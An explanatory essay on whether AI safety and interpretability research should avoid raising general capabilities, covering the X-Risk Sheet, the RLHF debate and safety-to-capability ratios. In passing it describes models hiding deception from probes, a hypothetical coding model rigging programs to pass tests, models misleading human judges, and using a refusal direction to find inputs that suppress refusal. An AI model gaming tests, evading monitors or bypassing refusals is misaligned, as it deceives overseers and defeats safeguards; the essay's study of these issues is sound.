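# Capability-externality rules and safety-to-capability ratios for judging interpretability research

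## Why safety research is asked to account for its effect on capabilities

AI safety research tries to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Safety researchers study the same models as the rest of the field and use many of the same techniques, so a safety project can make models better at almost everything, including the things that worried the researchers. Some of them therefore hold that safety work should cause little or no general improvement in AI systems, or should at least improve safety more than it improves general capabilities, and they have proposed rules, ratios and statistical tests to check this. Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, is an awkward case for all of these because an explanation of how a model works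 is useful both for making it safe and for building a stronger one.

### Capabilities and their side effects

General capabilities are skills useful across most tasks, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficient learning. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) restrict the term to typical tasks and environments, because no learning method can excel at every task that can be defined mathematically. Their proxies for general capabilities include accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and scores in Atari video games.

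A capabilities externality is a rise in general capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy (being right), calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. A team that wants to make a language model more truthful could raise its truthfulness score by improving accuracy alone, which would also improve its performance on most other tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers who want a clear gain in safety work on calibration and honesty.

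*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts a small example. Researchers took apart a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. They found that it used a Fourier transform, a technique that represents numbers as combinations of waves. Nobody had designed that method, and the network's correct answers alone would not have revealed it.

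### The order in which technologies arrive

The worry about side effects comes from an older idea about technology in general. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might destroy itself, starts from the observation that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop. Bans are imperfect. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots that can consume the natural environment could end humanity. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first.

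Bostrom called the resulting policy differential technological development. It aims to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means putting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ahead of biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it means having defences in place before many independent powers have the means of attack, because a technology that many parties share is extremely hard to contain. Bostrom considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless responsible countries made them.

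AI's place in this scheme is not obvious. Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He argued that its dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other risks, for example by shortening the period in which dangerous nanotechnology exists without a defence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the same principle but lists advanced AI among the risky technologies to delay, and AI safety research among the things to fund in the meantime. So the principle supports holding back AI capabilities only for someone who has already classed them among the dangerous technologies.

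There are also doubts about the principle itself. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concedes that the necessary coordination may be hard. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on faster defensive technology, because defence would have to work in every relevant domain. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a simple model to argue that faster science favours defence even if nobody chooses what to speed up.

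The model supposes that large organisations can use all current technology while small ones, the likely attackers, lag behind. Suppose the lag is *T* years and technology grows at a rate *g* per year. Then large organisations have (1 + *g*)^*T* times as much technology as small ones. If a share *s* of technology is useful for defence and a share *o* for attack, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is

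(*s* / *o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*.

With a lag of 20 years, growth of 2 percent multiplies *s*/*o* by about 1.49, and growth of 4 percent multiplies it by about 2.19. Raising growth from 2 to 4 percent therefore improves the balance by nearly half on its own, even when science produces far more offensive technology than defensive.

But the advantage depends entirely on the lag. The same analysis considers an AI that gives small organisations access to some fraction of the technology normally out of their reach. Faster science still helps if they get only part of that technology. If they get all of it, the lag disappears, the ratio is *s*/*o* at any speed, and only changing what science produces can improve it. Differential development matters most in this case, and people who worry about widely available AI tend to have something like it in mind.

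### From technologies to single projects

Bostrom was writing about the choices societies make about entire technologies. An individual researcher rarely gets to choose between vaccines and weapons. She has one project, and once she publishes it, anyone can use the result for any purpose.

Hendrycks and Mazeika picture a division of labour in which other researchers advance general capabilities while safety researchers "differentially" improve safety, a term for which they cite Bostrom. They say safety research should make safety improve more than it would have by default. The default matters because the rest of the field is raising capabilities anyway, which brings some safety improvements with it. A safety project that only adds more of the same mix of capability and safety gains is close to what Bostrom called neutral.

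Safety research has to account for its effect on capabilities because greater capability can make a model either safer or more dangerous. A more capable model makes fewer accidental errors. Understanding the world better makes it less likely to cause unwanted side effects, and planning further ahead may help it avoid steps that it cannot undo. But the same planning ability lets it carry out harder tasks for a malicious user, or in pursuit of a goal that its developers failed to notice. Hendrycks and Mazeika point to the distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. Sometimes a single skill can both help and harm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that systems that find software vulnerabilities help both the people who repair the software and the people who attack it.

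Whether a rise in capability improves safety depends on which failures one expects. Greater capability prevents many failures of incompetence, such as misreading a scan or sending the wrong command to a power grid, but it makes the damage worse when the user or the model has bad aims. Someone who mostly fears incompetence will therefore tolerate a large capabilities externality that someone who mostly fears misuse or misalignment would not, and the two can disagree about a project even if they agree on every measurement.

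*Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that automating AI research may speed up capabilities work more than safety work, because safety is harder to measure. Capabilities could then advance faster than the safeguards they need, and a safety project that also improves capabilities would widen that gap.

### Reading, changing and designing models

Interpretability covers several activities with very different side effects. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by what its findings enable people to do, and sorts the resulting actions by what each one affects. Externalities can be divided similarly, by whether someone uses an interpretability result to read a model, change a model, or inform the design of new ones.

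A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. The weights, which are learned during training, determine how each layer turns one list into the next. Most of the methods below examine or alter activations, and a few alter weights.

#### Reading a model

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations, such as whether a user's request is malicious. Probes take little compute, and developers can run them while a model is in use. But probes detect correlations, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed by relying on information the model never uses.

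A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use it because of superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so that a single neuron rarely corresponds to a single concept. The split loses a good deal of information. When researchers replaced the original activations in GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

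Circuit analysis looks for the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Researchers treat the network as a graph of connected components, swap activations between a normal input and an altered one, and keep the components where the swap changes the answer. Sharkey and colleagues report that a circuit may describe a model's average behaviour on a task well but its behaviour on any single example badly.

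In an audit, researchers check a whole model for hidden problems, such as planted backdoors or the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic, for example, analysed internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude. Auditors combine these methods with ordinary behavioural tests, and it is not always clear how much the internal methods add. According to Barez and colleagues, automated auditing agents have so far gained no clear advantage from interpretability tools.

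#### Changing a model

Steering alters a model's activations while it runs. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a developer wants to make a medical chatbot less sycophantic. The developer collects pairs of texts, one in which an assistant holds to its assessment and one in which it gives in to the user. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of text is a direction, *v*, and the developer adds some multiple of *v* to the chatbot's activations at every step. A direction extracted from one dataset often works less well on related tasks.

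Editing permanently changes a model's weights. One method, ROME, adds noise to the input, then restores the original activations one layer at a time to find which layer recovers the model's original answer. It then makes a small, targeted change to that layer's weights by adding a rank-one matrix. Early editing methods substantially damaged models' general capabilities, which is a negative capability externality. Newer methods have largely reduced this damage.

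Developers can use a model's internal activations to train it. In latent adversarial training, they disturb the model's internal representations while it learns, which Orgad and colleagues credit with removing backdoors and improving robustness. A developer could also penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception. This is riskier because a monitored model may learn to hide what the monitor looks for, and a penalty would encourage this.

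#### Informing the design of new models

What researchers learn from interpreting one model can also help them build later ones. Sharkey and colleagues count "improved network design" among the goals of understanding a network, along with faster inference, better choice of training data and more efficient architectures. Orgad and colleagues hope that interpretability can replace some of the trial and error in designing architectures, saving labour and compute. They also describe a robotics case in which researchers estimated how each training demonstration influenced the robot's behaviour, discarded the harmful ones, and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Orgad and colleagues present this as a success for interpretability, but it would violate a rule against advancing capabilities.

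By contrast, some researchers design networks to be easier to interpret, for example by forcing most of their activations or weights to be zero. Many of these networks have not performed competitively, so designing for safety in this way may reduce capability.

A single finding can serve more than one of these purposes. By reading the activations of chat models, researchers found a direction that controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. Others then used that direction to search for inputs that suppress refusal, which helps a developer test a model's defences and would also help an attacker get past them. The use therefore needs judging as well as the method.

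### Three questions about a project

Arguments over whether a project helped safety tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

1. Did the project raise general capabilities? A comparison of capability scores with and without the new method goes some way towards an answer, and the safety result plays no part in it. The X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for safety papers, belongs with this concern.
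2. Did the project raise safety by more than it raised capability? This needs a measurement of each and some way to compare them, such as the safety-capabilities ratio. A project can increase capability slightly and safety a great deal.
3. Does the project's safety measure merely track capability? This is a question about the measure, and the evidence comes from many models, most of which the project never touched. It is the question behind a later study of "safetywashing", the practice of presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

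A safety measure that rises with capability can still show a real safety gain if the models being compared are equally accurate. One example is anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the anomaly-detection scores of image classifiers against their accuracy on ImageNet. Among ordinary models the two rose together, so a researcher could improve detection just by building a more accurate classifier. Yet some methods improved detection without a substantial gain in accuracy. A team could also make progress on a safety measure unrelated to capability and release a much stronger model in the same paper, and only a separate capability test would show that capability had increased.

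## The rule that safety research should not advance general capabilities

Of the three questions, whether a project raised general capabilities is the easiest to turn into a rule that researchers can apply to their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a strict and a softer version of such a rule in 2022.

### The strict form and the softer form

Suppose a researcher wants to raise model A's score on some safety measure, such as resistance to attack. She might produce model B, which is safer by that measure and no more capable than A, or model C, which scores higher on both safety and general capabilities. Her paper could report the same safety gain in either case. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider B the clearer improvement, because C's added capability can help or harm safety.

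Under the softer form of the rule, researchers should improve the balance between safety and capability. Under the strict form, they should avoid general capabilities externalities. A project that raised safety a great deal and capability slightly would pass the softer form, if the two effects could be compared, but fail the strict one. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer the strict form as an extra precaution for people who want their effect on safety to be less mixed. To check compliance, a researcher measures how much her method improves the safety goal and how it affects things that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet. She can also report that her improvement is "approximately orthogonal" to general capabilities, though she decides how approximate it may be.

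Neither form implies that capabilities research is bad. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect humanity to need more capable AI eventually, and they would like safety researchers to work alongside capabilities researchers, much as information security engineers work alongside other software engineers. The rule is about how researchers should divide the work. Pretraining, which means training a model on broad data before fitting it to a particular task, has made models both more accurate and more robust. That is good for safety, but a safety researcher who worked on better pretraining would mostly add to what the rest of the field does anyway.

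Someone might agree that the balance is what ultimately matters and still prefer the strict form of the rule. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act was right, from a decision procedure, which a person should follow when choosing. A driver who never drinks before driving will sometimes refuse a glass of wine that would have done no harm, but she keeps to her rule because she doesn't trust the estimates she would make at the party. Safety researchers also have reasons to distrust their own estimates, since they want their projects to be worthwhile and their employers may profit from stronger models. But the strict form also rejects some good trades, so the case for it depends on how often researchers misjudge trades and how many good ones there are.

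Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety researchers don't need to advance general capabilities because there are plenty of important and tractable safety problems they can work on without doing so. If those problems ran out, and safety could make no further progress without some rise in capabilities, there would be a better case for accepting the externality. This exception would not cover someone who spends years on general capabilities in order to start on a safety problem afterwards.

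### The X-Risk Sheet

The X-Risk Sheet is a 15-question form on which researchers assess how their own paper affects existential risk. The first eight questions are about how the work might reduce that risk, and the last is a space for clarifications. Questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities. In paraphrase, they are:

9. *Overview.* How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
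10. *Red teaming.* How might the work hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks?
11. *General tasks.* Does the work advance a task that capabilities researchers usually work on?
12. *General goals.* Does the work improve any of a long list of general abilities, or facilitate research towards them? The list includes prediction, classification, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions.
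13. *Correlation with general aptitude.* Is the skill in question known to be highly predictable, in people, from general cognitive ability or level of education?
14. *Safety via capabilities.* Does safety improve along with, or because of, progress in other capabilities or in the study of AI?

Researchers answer questions 9 and 10 in prose. The simplest good answer to question 9 is that the work improves safety and has no appreciable capabilities externality. In question 10, researchers have to argue against themselves. Questions 11 to 14 have checkboxes, and a tick counts against the paper. A tick at question 11 or 12 suggests a clear externality, and one at question 14 suggests a relatively large one. Question 13 is less direct because it relies on the guess that a skill correlated with general aptitude in people is also correlated with it in models.

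The form has no pass mark. The blank version includes a warning that no individual answer decides whether a piece of research reduces existential risk, which seems right. A tick looks the same whether a method raises accuracy by a tenth of a point or by ten points. Question 13 is about a kind of skill, and a researcher could answer it without running a model. An empty box is ambiguous too, since researchers leave it blank both when the answer is no and when the question doesn't apply.

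#### Adversarial training

Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in the form for five existing papers. One is a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues on adversarial training, which makes a model much harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. During training, an algorithm searches for the change, within a size limit, that most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the altered input.

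In response to question 9, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the method lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and makes training considerably more expensive. The method improves security without making the model more capable, so it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. In response to question 10, they write that the paper doesn't advance capabilities, but mention that other researchers have used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. They leave all four boxes empty.

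Someone else could have filled in those boxes differently. Question 12 lists classification, and image classification is a standard task in capabilities research, so the empty boxes make sense only if we define the task as withstanding attacks. The language-model result might also have justified a tick, because question 12 covers research that a paper facilitates. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that this was a one-off improvement with limited potential, and that it wasn't part of the paper they were assessing. The form doesn't explain how much to count what other people do with a paper's method, so they had to decide that themselves.

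Question 8 covers competitive pressure. Researchers tick it if an approach trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic usefulness, because companies will be reluctant to adopt it. Hendrycks and Mazeika tick it for adversarial training and note that most image classifiers in real use are trained without the method. The loss of accuracy therefore counts in the paper's favor on question 9 but against it on question 8. A method that left capabilities unchanged would get the best result on the form as a whole.

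Hendrycks and Mazeika helped to write two of the other papers used as worked examples. One is about whether agents behave morally in text-based games. For that paper, the team made a widely used software library generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. The completed form describes this as a contribution to general capabilities research, but the box at question 12 is unticked on the grounds that the change was a small part of the work and other tools already gave similar speed-ups. The other paper is about anomaly detection, which could contribute to active learning, a technique for choosing the most useful training data. Its box is also unticked, because there has been little crossover so far. Both decisions are reasonable, but a less sympathetic reader could have ticked both boxes without misreading the question.

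### Filling in the form for an interpretability paper

A hypothetical paper studies a coding model that sometimes cheats by writing programs that pass the supplied tests without solving the problem. The researchers train a probe to recognise cheating from the model's activations. Of every 100 programs the model writes, 60 are correct, 20 are rigged to pass the tests and 20 are honest failures. The probe flags 16 of the rigged programs, but also mistakenly flags 3 correct programs and 1 honest failure.

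Now suppose a developer discards the 20 flagged programs and has the model try again. If the new attempts follow the usual proportions, they produce 12 correct programs and 4 rigged ones. The developer now has 57 + 12 = 69 correct programs and 4 + 4 = 8 rigged ones. Rigged programs have fallen from 20 to 8, and correct programs have risen from 60 to 69, without any change to the model's weights.

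| Question | A favourable answer | An unfavourable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9. Overview | Cheating falls by more than half and the model is unchanged | The developer gets 9 more correct programs per 100 |
| 10. Red teaming | Developers could retry flagged programs, but better tests would give them the same benefit | Developers could use the probe to pick out good code and train stronger models on it |
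| 11. General tasks | Empty: the task is detecting cheating | Ticked: the result is better programming |
| 12. General goals | Empty: the retries are a by-product | Ticked: the work helps with generation, which is on the list |
| 13. General aptitude | Empty: nobody has tested whether aptitude predicts this skill | Ticked: it takes a good programmer to spot a rigged program |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Empty: the probe works on a fixed model | Ticked: learning how a model represents cheating advances the study of AI |

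Some of this is a matter of fact. Anyone can count the programs and confirm that the weights are the same. Someone could settle question 13 by testing programmers, after deciding whether the relevant skill is programming or detecting cheating.

The other answers are mostly matters of judgement. Hendrycks and Mazeika evidently don't read question 14 literally. A literal reading would apply to every interpretability paper, since explaining how a model works advances the study of AI, but they leave the box empty for a paper that reverse-engineered the triggers of backdoors hidden in neural networks, which is close to interpretability.

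The most important judgement is what to measure. A capability test of the model alone would show no externality, while a test of the model with the probe and the retries would show a gain of nine points. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure whether their method *can be used* to increase general capabilities. By that wording, the team should report the nine points even if they never intended anyone to use the probe this way. They could argue that programming is too narrow to count as a general capability, but that would be hard to defend because programming has so many uses.

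### Narrowing the goal

A researcher whose project has a capabilities externality can sometimes keep the safety goal and drop the part that advances capabilities. For example, dividing truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty is meant to let researchers work on calibration and honesty without pursuing accuracy, the only one of the three that is itself a capability goal.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, reports 90 percent confidence in each answer, and gets 60 right. A team could teach it enough to get 90 right, which would make it more truthful and considerably more capable. The team could instead train it to report 60 percent confidence, which would make it calibrated without changing how many questions it gets right.

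Honesty, meaning that a model asserts what it holds to be true, is harder to separate from accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers might assess it from the model's internal representations. Suppose that in 10 of the 40 wrong answers, the model had represented the right answer internally but told the user what the user wanted to hear. Making the model honest would raise its score from 60 to 70 without teaching it anything new, but anyone who looks only at the score will see a gain in accuracy. So the division is clearly defined, but it can still fail to sort measurements.

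Hendrycks and Mazeika narrow several other goals the same way. They worry that training models on what users prefer makes the models more generally intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. They propose instead that models learn more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. In computer security, they recommend working on tools that detect threats, not on tools that automatically break into systems. They say their proposal to improve political leaders' decisions with AI is tentative, and they would think less of it if its capabilities externalities proved hard to avoid.

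Narrowing is less convincing when the goal requires a very capable system. They recommend research on AI that can do moral philosophy, and specify that this work should use existing capabilities and avoid advancing general research or truth-finding. Yet they hope that advanced work in this area would produce original insights and perhaps seminal philosophy papers. It is hard to see how a system could do that without being good at research in general. The proposal for political leaders has a similar problem, because it might eventually involve superhuman forecasts of world events, and general prediction is the first item on the list in question 12.

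### Objections to the rule

#### Some problems need capable models

Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in sufficiently capable models. For example, researchers can't study sophisticated deception in a model too weak to carry it out. Some people conclude that safety researchers should help build stronger models.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that the rest of the field is already building stronger models, which safety researchers can use once they exist. This argument holds even if the most valuable safety research will be done on models close to the dangerous level, because that is a reason to prepare for those models but not an obvious reason to build them sooner. However, waiting works only if safety researchers get access to the new models and enough time to study them before companies deploy them.

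A more ambitious version of this objection is that an organisation with good motives should race to build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any organisation could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they think it might reduce risk more by putting the resources into safety research.

#### Safer products reach the market sooner

Companies are more willing to release a product that seems safe. A safety method could therefore speed up the spread of AI without making any model more capable, and capability tests would not detect this. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the related worry that safety work will give people a false sense of security and lead them to deploy models too early. They agree that the field should guard against this in future, as other industries do, but in 2022 they were more concerned that many companies had no safety research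 team.

If the objection were a reason to avoid safety work, it would rule out almost all efforts to make AI safer. Nearly any successful safety method makes AI more attractive to use, and even public warnings about AI draw attention and investment to it. Defenders of the rule can restrict it to general capabilities, which researchers can at least try to measure, and treat commercial appeal as a separate and usually smaller problem.

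#### A strict rule excludes valuable work

This objection is the most damaging to the strict form of the rule, as robustness research shows. Customers can't rely on a model that fails unpredictably, so research that makes practical systems more dependable also makes them more valuable. Whether the strict rule excludes this research depends largely on how "capability" is defined. If it means anything that makes AI more useful, the rule excludes much of the research, but if it means general skill, the rule allows most work on adversarial robustness, because adversarial training lowers accuracy.

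Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would break the strict rule even under a better definition. In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that people will judge highly. This makes models more helpful and better at carrying out instructions, and both are on the list in question 12. Under the strict rule, safety researchers should not have worked on it.

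*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 essay evidently by Paul Christiano, defends the decision to work on RLHF. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* credits him with inventing the method. Christiano argues that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solutions. Once RLHF exists, they can study how it fails, for example by training a model that learns to mislead the people judging it. RLHF also supplies parts for more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge. Christiano adds that a community that avoided everything useful, and perhaps engineering altogether, would be badly placed to put its own ideas into practice.

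He also thinks safety research does little harm by accelerating AI progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he makes what he calls a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He suspects that avoiding RLHF would have gained less time than it seems, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested in it more abruptly.

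A critic in the comments thinks the harm was far greater. The critic argues that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to something like $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. The reply in the same thread is that RLHF improved the model only modestly, and that ChatGPT's conversational design and ease of access mattered more. On this view, the public would soon have discovered how good language models had become anyway.

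OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave some evidence for this reply in an interview that same month. He said that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to outside developers for about ten months before OpenAI released the chatbot (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). If the model alone had been enough to start a race, one would probably have started during those months. This doesn't show that human feedback was unimportant, because the same chatbot might have failed with a less helpful model behind it.

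The two estimates are far apart, and a capability benchmark couldn't settle the disagreement. It could show how much RLHF improved a particular model, but not what companies and investors would have done without RLHF. The strict rule therefore appeals to people who distrust guesses about this, though anyone who agrees with Christiano about the benefits would expect it to block useful research. He still thinks researchers should have to argue that an RLHF project helps with an important failure, but he doesn't require the project to have zero capability externality.

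Altman rejected the distinction that the rule depends on. In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* he describes capabilities and alignment as "almost the same thing", since progress on each has helped the other. If that were true in general, no one could follow the rule. But adversarial training makes models harder to attack and less accurate, so progress on one does not always help the other. And for someone who mainly fears that a model will pursue the wrong goals, reaching a dangerous level of capability sooner is no improvement unless models at that level are safer than they would otherwise have been.

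Leading interpretability researchers did not follow the strict form of the rule in 2025 and 2026. Sharkey and colleagues hoped for better network design, and Orgad and colleagues welcomed a saving in training data. Both are capability gains that the researchers wanted, so they can't be excused as side effects. A supporter of the softer form could still accept them if safety gained more than capabilities did.

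## Ratios and other measures of differential progress

The softer form of the rule lets a project raise capabilities as long as safety gains more, so applying it requires comparing the two gains. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers "so to speak, improve a safety-capabilities ratio". They give no formula, so the ones below are reconstructions. All of them use the change in safety and the change in capability, but they can rank the same projects differently.

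### Models A, B and C in numbers

In the comparison from the previous section, models B and C are equally safe and both safer than model A, but only C is also more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A scores 40 on safety and 60 on capability, B scores 50 and 60, and C scores 50 and 75. Dividing safety by capability gives 0.67 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.67 for C. This fits the view of Hendrycks and Mazeika that B improves the balance and C does not, but only because C's capability rose so much. If C had scored 70 on capability, its ratio would be 0.71, and judged by the ratio alone it would be an improvement on A.

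One could instead divide the change in safety by the change in capability. Going from A to C adds 10 points of safety and 15 of capability, for a ratio of 0.67. Going from A to B adds 10 points of safety and no capability, so the ratio is undefined for B, the model that Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer.

Their practical advice is sounder than the ratio. They ask researchers to measure how every method affects both safety and capabilities, and to report the two results together to show that total risk falls. A project can improve a ratio without reducing total risk, as the examples below show. Reporting both numbers also lets readers weigh them for themselves, which they can't do with the ratio alone.

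### When a project raises the field's ratio

Let *S* be the field's total safety and *C* its total capability, both positive. A project adds Δ*S* to one and Δ*C* to the other. It raises the field's ratio if

(*S* + Δ*S*) / (*C* + Δ*C*) > *S* / *C*.

Multiplying out and cancelling the term *SC* leaves

*C* × Δ*S* > *S* × Δ*C*.

If Δ*C* is positive, we can divide both sides by *C* × Δ*C*:

Δ*S* / Δ*C* > *S* / *C*.

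A project raises the field's safety-to-capability ratio exactly when its own ratio is higher than the field's current one, just as a new grade raises a student's average only if it is above that average.

Suppose the field has *S* = 20 and *C* = 80, a ratio of 0.25, and is considering a new training method, a monitoring tool and a small patch.

| Project | Safety gain | Capability gain | Project's ratio | Field's ratio afterwards |
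| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training method | 3 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2556 |
| Monitoring tool | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2622 |
| Patch | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.2512 |

Each project's ratio is above 0.25, so each would raise the field's ratio. The patch has by far the highest ratio, ten times that of the monitoring tool, but it raises the field's ratio only about a tenth as much. Even the training method, with a ratio of 0.3, raises it more than four times as much as the patch. A project's ratio doesn't measure its size, so a funder who ranked projects by ratio would put first the one that raises the field's ratio least.

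That funder would be right if projects like the patch were plentiful and the only limit were how much added capability the field could accept. A hundred patches would add 10 units of safety and 0.1 units of capability, while the monitoring tool adds 1 unit of safety and the same amount of capability. But researchers' time is also limited, and a hundred patches may take far more of it than one tool.

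The field's ratio takes size into account, but it has a peculiar feature of its own. Writing *R* for *S*/*C*, the change in the field's ratio works out as

(Δ*S* − *R* × Δ*C*) / (*C* + Δ*C*).

The numerator deducts *R* units of safety for each unit of capability. For the training method, that is 3 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.5. The deduction is 0.25 per unit only because the field stands at 20 units of safety and 80 of capability. If *S* were 30, the field's ratio would be 0.375 and the same training method would lower it to 0.367, even though the method and its dangers would not have changed. In a field that has neglected safety, a method can therefore raise the ratio while adding less safety per unit of capability, which seems backwards.

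#### Ratios with a natural dividing line

Some ratios avoid this problem. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a computer system with several layers of defence and compares how quickly defenders detect an attacker with how quickly the attacker gets past a defence. Because both are speeds, the ratio has a meaningful threshold at one, above which defenders typically detect attackers faster than attackers get past defences. A small change in this ratio offsets an exponential change in the number of attacks. A ratio of an anomaly-detection score to an accuracy score has no comparable threshold at one.

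A few measures of AI research come closer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies ask their staff how much AI tools speed up their work, and compare safety teams with teams that train new models. If the tools made safety researchers 20 percent faster and the others 50 percent faster, the ratio would be 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. A value below one would mean that the tools were speeding up capabilities work more than safety work. Companies could also compare how fast AI systems are improving at the two kinds of research task, or run trials of teams with and without AI. Current tests mostly cover software engineering, and the paper calls for more tests of safety tasks such as interpretability. Even good tests would measure only the speed of research, and a safety team that works 20 percent faster doesn't necessarily make models 20 percent safer, or safer at all.

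### When the capability gain is zero or negative

Good safety work often adds no capability or takes some away. Adversarial training, for example, makes image classifiers harder to attack but less accurate. Safety-to-capability ratios work worst for such projects, even though a measure of differential progress should handle them best.

The safety-to-capability ratio is undefined if the capability gain is zero. If we treat it as infinite instead, a project that adds 0.1 units of safety ties with one that adds 10. If the gain is negative, the ratio doesn't distinguish the best projects from the worst. A project that adds 2 units of safety and removes 1 of capability has a ratio of −2, as does one that removes 2 units of safety and adds 1 of capability.

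Capability gains close to zero also make the ratio unreliable, because small measurement errors can change it greatly. Suppose a method adds 1 point of safety and appears to add 0.1 points of capability, but the capability test is accurate only to within 0.2 points. The true capability change could be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, so the ratio could be 3.3, 1,000 or −10.

This happens with real methods. *ReSI* (2026) tests a way of improving the safety of language models on four models. For three of them, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, stayed the same or rose, while scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, changed by between −0.90 and +2.30 percentage points. The fourth, Ministral, had larger losses in reasoning and knowledge. All four lost between 1.31 and 2.07 points on a test of following instructions. A researcher computing a ratio for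 this method could make the denominator positive, negative or possibly zero by choosing the model and the test. With an invented safety gain of 10 points, the two ends of the MMLU-Pro range give ratios of about −11 and 4.3. The comparisons come from single runs, so some of the smaller changes may be chance.

The field's ratio at least stays defined for zero and negative changes, and the condition *C* × Δ*S* > *S* × Δ*C* still works, as long as total capability remains positive. But the ratio can rise even when a project reduces safety. A project that removed 1 unit of safety and 10 of capability would take the field from 20/80 to 19/70, raising the ratio from 0.25 to 0.271. That is higher than the ratio produced by any project in the table, although none of those projects reduces total safety.

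### Subtracting instead of dividing

Economists usually handle side effects by subtracting the cost from the benefit. Applied here, that gives a net form:

net value = *v* × Δ*S* − *h* × Δ*C*,

where *v* is the value of one unit of safety and *h* is the harm done by one unit of capability. Zero and negative changes cause no trouble, and a project twice as large counts twice as much. The price is that someone has to choose *v* and *h*, which means putting safety and capability in common units.

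With *v* = 1, the training method is worth 3 − 10*h*. At *h* = 0.1 it is worth 2, more than the monitoring tool (0.99) or the patch (about 0.1). Once *h* passes roughly 0.2, the monitoring tool is worth the most. At *h* = 0.3 the training method is worth nothing, and at *h* = 1 it is worth −7, while the monitoring tool is still worth 0.9. So a project can raise the field's ratio and still do more harm than good, as the training method does whenever *h* is above 0.3.

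The training method's net value changes sign when *h* equals the method's ratio, because setting the net value to zero gives *h*/*v* = Δ*S*/Δ*C*. A project's ratio is therefore how harmful capability would have to be for the project to stop being worthwhile, which is 10 for the monitoring tool and 100 for the patch. Someone who doesn't know *h* but fears that it might be large has a reason to look at the ratio, though they still can't tell from it whether the project is worth anyone's time.

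The net form also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Someone who follows the strict rule acts as though *h* were so large that no realistic safety gain could outweigh an appreciable rise in capability. Someone who mostly fears accidents caused by incompetence might choose an *h* near zero, or a negative one, which would count extra capability as a benefit.

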